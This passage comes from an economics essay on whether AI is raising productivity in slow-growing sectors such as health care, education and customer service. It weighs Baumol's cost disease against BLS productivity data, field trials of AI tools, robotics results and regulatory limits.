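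New products can also slow measured growth by drawing spending away from the things that are improving fastest. Suppose machines double their output of established products every year, but people spend only 4% of their money on these and the rest on recent inventions that machines still make slowly. The doubling then adds less than 3% a year to GDP. Because this slowdown doesn't depend on human labour, it could persist after full automation.

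But new products do not always keep measured growth low. If the stock of machines grows by 30% a year and each machine produces as much as before, output at existing prices also grows by 30%, whether the machines make old products or new ones. The accounts would omit the value of greater variety but include the increase in production. Low measured growth in a fully automated economy would therefore mean that the stock of machines was not growing quickly, or that machines were becoming less productive as they moved into new kinds of work.

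Davidson's 30% threshold is for growth in measured world output, so a forecast based on it fails if the accounts show growth of 5%, however much people's lives have changed. Someone who expects a transformation that GDP will miss needs to name another measure in advance, such as electricity use, the number of working robots or the death rate from cancer, because otherwise slow growth could never count against the forecast.

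## Whether AI is raising productivity in the slow sectors

Slow sectors limit economic growth only while their productivity grows slowly. Generative AI came into wide use in 2023, so official statistics and a growing number of trials now offer some evidence on whether productivity in those sectors is growing faster.

American output per hour outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That was about average for the business cycle that began in 2019, for which the Bureau raised its estimate to 2.2% a year in March 2026. The Bureau's *Productivity News Releases* put growth in the third quarter alone at an annual rate of 3.6%, but quarterly rates vary widely, and the rate a year earlier was 5.2%.

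The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* puts the current trend in productivity growth, the baseline for comparison, at 2.5% a year, up from less than 2.0% between 2009 and 2019. Part of the improvement may come from miscounted workers. Many employers include unauthorised immigrants in their reported headcount, but the state insurance records that the statistical agency uses to correct its figures omit them. If the correction removes those workers' hours but not their output, productivity appears to rise. The March revision did lower hours worked from mid-2024 onwards while leaving output unchanged.

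Total factor productivity (TFP) has been weaker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that TFP grew by 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025, slowing in both years. Capital grew by 2.7% in 2025 and labour by 1.1%, so some of the gain in output per hour came from giving each worker more equipment.

### Productivity by industry

The table, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity increased in 12 out of 21 major industries* (2026), covers 2019 to 2024. All figures are in per cent a year, and labour input is hours worked, adjusted for workers' skills.

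| | TFP | Output | Labour input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical services | 2.5 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Information | 1.8 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| Retail trade | 1.4 | 3.4 | −0.5 |
| Health care and social assistance | 0.7 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Accommodation and food services | 0.6 | 2.1 | −0.3 |
| Educational services | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 0.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Manufacturing | −0.1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
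| Construction | −0.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Productivity grew slowly in education and the arts, as Baumol would have expected, but manufacturing, his model of a progressive sector, did worse than health care. Office-based services that use a lot of software had the fastest growth in the table. AI can't have contributed much to these averages, because most of the period came before its wide use and the pandemic disrupted the middle of it. The agency revised the 2024 data two months after publishing this table, as its *Revised Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2026) explains.

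Figures for 2025 show no broad acceleration in productivity growth. TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries, according to a Targeted News Service summary of the official release of 20 November 2026. Wholesale trade had the largest increase, although its record over the previous five years was among the worst.

A single year's productivity figure can mean little. In education, measured output rose by 12.4% in 2024 and output per hour by 11.3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025). Schools and colleges are unlikely to have taught an eighth more in one year. A likelier explanation is that education bought 19.5% more energy, materials and services from other firms, while its labour input grew by 1.6%, according to the agency's *Total factor productivity and related data, 2024* (2025). Buying more services raises output per hour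 without any change in how well teachers teach, and education's TFP rose by only 1.2%.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) covers 30 service industries in finer detail. In 2025, output per hour rose by 12.9% in software publishing, 4.5% in full-service restaurants and 2.1% in medical laboratories. It fell by 0.2% in engineering services and 8.5% among couriers. Output per hour rose in half of the industries, compared with 22 of the 30 from 2007 to 2019, though a single year's figure is more erratic than a twelve-year average.

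Software publishers are the clearest candidate for an AI effect, since AI now writes much of their code. But their productivity had already grown by 9.7% a year over the long run, so a 12.9% rise in one year is good but hardly a break with the past. The list leaves out hospitals, nursing homes and schools. It also no longer includes accounting and bookkeeping, where AI might be expected to affect productivity early, because the agency's source data changed.

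### Where the jobs are growing

Employment follows Baumol's prediction more closely. Between September 2025 and September 2026, American health care added 372,000 jobs (2.0%), while the rest of the economy added 124,000 (0.1%). Wager, Hughes-Cromwick and colleagues report in *Is This A Healthcare Economy?* that health care now has 11.7% of all jobs, the highest share on record. In November 2026 health care gained 17,000 jobs while total employment fell by 6,000, although Rainey (2026) notes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that health care's gain was smaller than in earlier months.

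An ageing population, more chronic illness, or insurance that shields patients from rising prices could produce the same pattern without any gap in productivity. Wager and colleagues mention all three, but they also suggest that hands-on work is harder to automate or send abroad, which is closer to Baumol's explanation.

The pattern of job losses is a partial test of whether progress elsewhere is releasing workers. If it is, the losses should have come where productivity was rising quickly. The information sector fits, but finance also lost jobs, and its TFP had been falling by 0.4% a year. Government employment fell too, but budget decisions are a more obvious cause than automation. Cheap labour may also be helping care providers to expand. Average hourly pay rose by 3% in the year to November while prices rose by 3.7%, so if carers' pay followed the average, an hour of care became slightly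 cheaper relative to other things. Over a long period, the cost disease should make care relatively more expensive.

The job shift has had little effect on growth so far. At the latest pace, health care's share of employment rises by about 0.2 percentage points a year. If productivity there grows two points more slowly than elsewhere, the shift lowers overall growth by 0.004 points in the first year and 0.04 points after ten years. Even if output per worker in health care were also a third below average, the continuing shift would lower growth by less than 0.1 points a year.

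Haver Analytics warned in September 2025 that AI gains inside clinics might only offset the drag on growth from workers shifting into health care. But health care employs 11.7% of the workforce, so raising its productivity growth by one percentage point would add about 0.12 points to overall growth, more than the shift takes away. It would be harder to achieve a gain that large across the whole sector.

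Official projections can't settle whether that will happen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that private health care and social assistance will provide about 37% of all new jobs between 2025 and 2035, and that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs. Home health and personal care aides account for 847,300 of the additional jobs, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). But the Bureau assumes that productivity will grow roughly as it has in the past, which is the premise that needs testing, because it says it has no data on how AI will affect one industry compared with another.

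### Medicine

Trials address the question more directly, because they compare similar people working with and without AI. One of the largest concerned breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to that procedure or to one in which AI first scored each image for risk. Each image then went to one radiologist, or to two if its score was among the highest.

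The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and the radiologists found 6.1 cancers per thousand women instead of 5.1. Each reading therefore covered about 80% more women, with no sign of a loss in quality. This is a large gain in work that depends on highly trained people, and it came from using AI for both triage and diagnosis. But most of the service is unchanged, because someone must still take the images and treat the patients. If reading accounted for a tenth of the cost of a screening programme, 44% fewer readings would save a little over 4% of the total.

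AI has produced smaller savings in medical documentation. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors to use one of two AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes, or to use no tool. One tool cut the time spent on each note by 9.5% relative to the control group, while the other made no clear difference. Doctors used the tools in only about a third of visits, so the effect could grow with use. But if notes took a fifth of a doctor's day, a 9.5% saving would free less than 2% of the day, perhaps ten minutes. If doctors used that time to go home earlier, they would benefit, but the clinic's measured output would not rise.

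AI can also improve care without speeding it up. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) examined 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, which worked with OpenAI on the project. Some clinicians had an AI system that checked their decisions during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without the system. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered did not differ clearly between the groups.

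Any gain in Nairobi would appear in accounts that measure patients' health, such as Cutler and colleagues', but not in a count of visits. The medical trials therefore provide good evidence that AI can raise output in particular tasks, but very little evidence about the cost of running a hospital.

### Schools and tutoring

In education, results depend heavily on how students use the technology. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class for 194 physics students at Harvard. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The tutor had carefully prepared material, and the trial covered only two lessons, so it can't show whether students would keep working with the tutor for a whole year.

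A field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey shows that students can also learn less when they practise with AI. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave some students an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice and others a version that offered hints instead of answers. Scores on the practice problems rose by 48% with the ordinary chatbot and 127% with the hint-giving version. When the students then took an exam without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without a chatbot. The hint-giving version avoided most of this harm but did not raise exam results.

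A school in Turkey would have recorded a huge improvement in productivity if it had counted completed exercises, but no improvement, or a loss, if it had tested what pupils had learned. A Stanford review found the same division in the wider literature, according to *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, November 2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. Of 1,686 papers, only 52, or about 3%, could test cause and effect.

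AI can also support a human tutor. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Tutor CoPilot*, randomly gave some of 900 tutors an assistant that suggested what to say next to a struggling pupil. Pupils whose tutors had the assistant were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, at a cost of about $20 per tutor a year. The pupils got better lessons, but the number of tutors stayed the same, so the wage bill remained. A better test of Baumol's argument would give a school fewer teaching hours per pupil and compare results over several years, which these trials didn't attempt.

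### Customer service

Call centres provide the best evidence that AI is changing employment as well as the speed of a task. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. AI was only advising people at that stage, but newer systems can handle a complete conversation.

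Revelio Labs (October 2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, reports that employment is 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. It amounts to about 2% a year, so it is slow by the standards of the forecasts in which AI soon takes over most office work. The timing is suggestive, but companies also cut support staff for other reasons. In the Philippines, one of the main centres of the industry, contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the trade association quoted by The Straits Times (November 2026) in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*

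If fewer customer service agents are resolving as many problems, an activity that once looked stagnant has become progressive. Employment figures alone can't establish that, since companies might be answering fewer calls or giving worse service. Growth also depends on where the workers go. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of those who moved on found other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. That seems to fit the surplus-labour account better than a smooth transfer into the remaining bottlenecks.

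### From a faster task to a more productive sector

Reading scans in half the time won't help a hospital treat more patients if they are all waiting for surgery. Bontadini and colleagues think the data so far fit a mixture of weak links, such as surgery here, and too little investment in reorganising work around AI. Firms should reorganise as they learn, perhaps over a decade, but a weak link remains until someone finds a faster way to do that task.

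They also regard coordination as a task in its own right, which involves assigning work, checking progress and adjusting plans. AI can already do parts of it, such as monitoring supplies or summarising results. If it could do the rest, hospitals might become more productive sooner after a successful trial. This is plausible, but there is much less evidence on it than on notes and mammograms.

### Physical care and manual work

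Most of the growth in care jobs is in work with bodies, beds and kitchens, which software can't do without a robot. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts with 96% success in a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks.

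The 61% result is impressive because language models were not built to move limbs, and it suggests that progress in general AI can carry over to physical work. But reliability is still far below what care requires. A robot that fails once in 25 attempts can be useful in a factory, where a worker can pick up a dropped part. At that rate, a home aide who helped with 50 physical tasks in a shift would fail twice, and one of those failures might be a client's fall. Homes also vary far more than production lines. Neither test measured output per hour or the cost of supervision, which would decide whether a sufficiently safe robot replaces an aide.

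### Why some work stays human

People may keep doing a task because machines can't do it, because the law reserves it for a person, or because customers want a person to do it. These reasons all have the same effect in the task models, where people do a fixed share of the work, but better AI affects them very differently.

AI progress most directly affects weak links that exist because machines can't do a task. Machines can already do some of the work of reading mammograms and answering support calls. The robot results suggest that physical work will follow, though they give little indication of when. It would be rash to assume that machines will never do a task because they fail at it in 2026, or that a 96% success rate will soon become 99.99%.

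Some rules keep AI out of slow sectors, however good it becomes. In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI (Education Week, September 2026, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. An AI tutor can't raise productivity in those classrooms while the rules stand. Illinois has barred AI from providing psychotherapy since August 2025, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative work.

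Rules can also loosen as evidence builds up. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews routine prescriptions, a job that normally needs a licensed clinician. More capable AI indirectly encourages such changes by increasing the benefits a ban would forgo and by making it easier to show that a system is safe. It could also lead to tighter rules if professional groups fought harder to protect their members' work, or if a widely reported accident prompted new restrictions. Forecasts of automation therefore need to consider politics as well as technology.

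Customers' wishes are the hardest of the three to predict. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) compared replies that people and AI wrote to someone describing a personal situation. Recipients felt more heard after the AI's replies, but they felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. Better wording can't remove that effect, because it depends on who the recipient thinks wrote the reply.

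Some customers don't mind being served by a machine, or prefer it. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. A recruitment firm randomly assigned them to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Of those who could choose, 78% picked the AI. This is some reason to doubt guesses about which services will stay human, since people might have been expected to insist on a human for a job interview.

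People's choices also depend on price. A family might prefer a human carer at $20 an hour but accept a robot if the carer cost $60. The cost disease would then push customers towards machines. But when customers are buying a person's attention, a machine supplies a different product, as a recording does for concert-goers.
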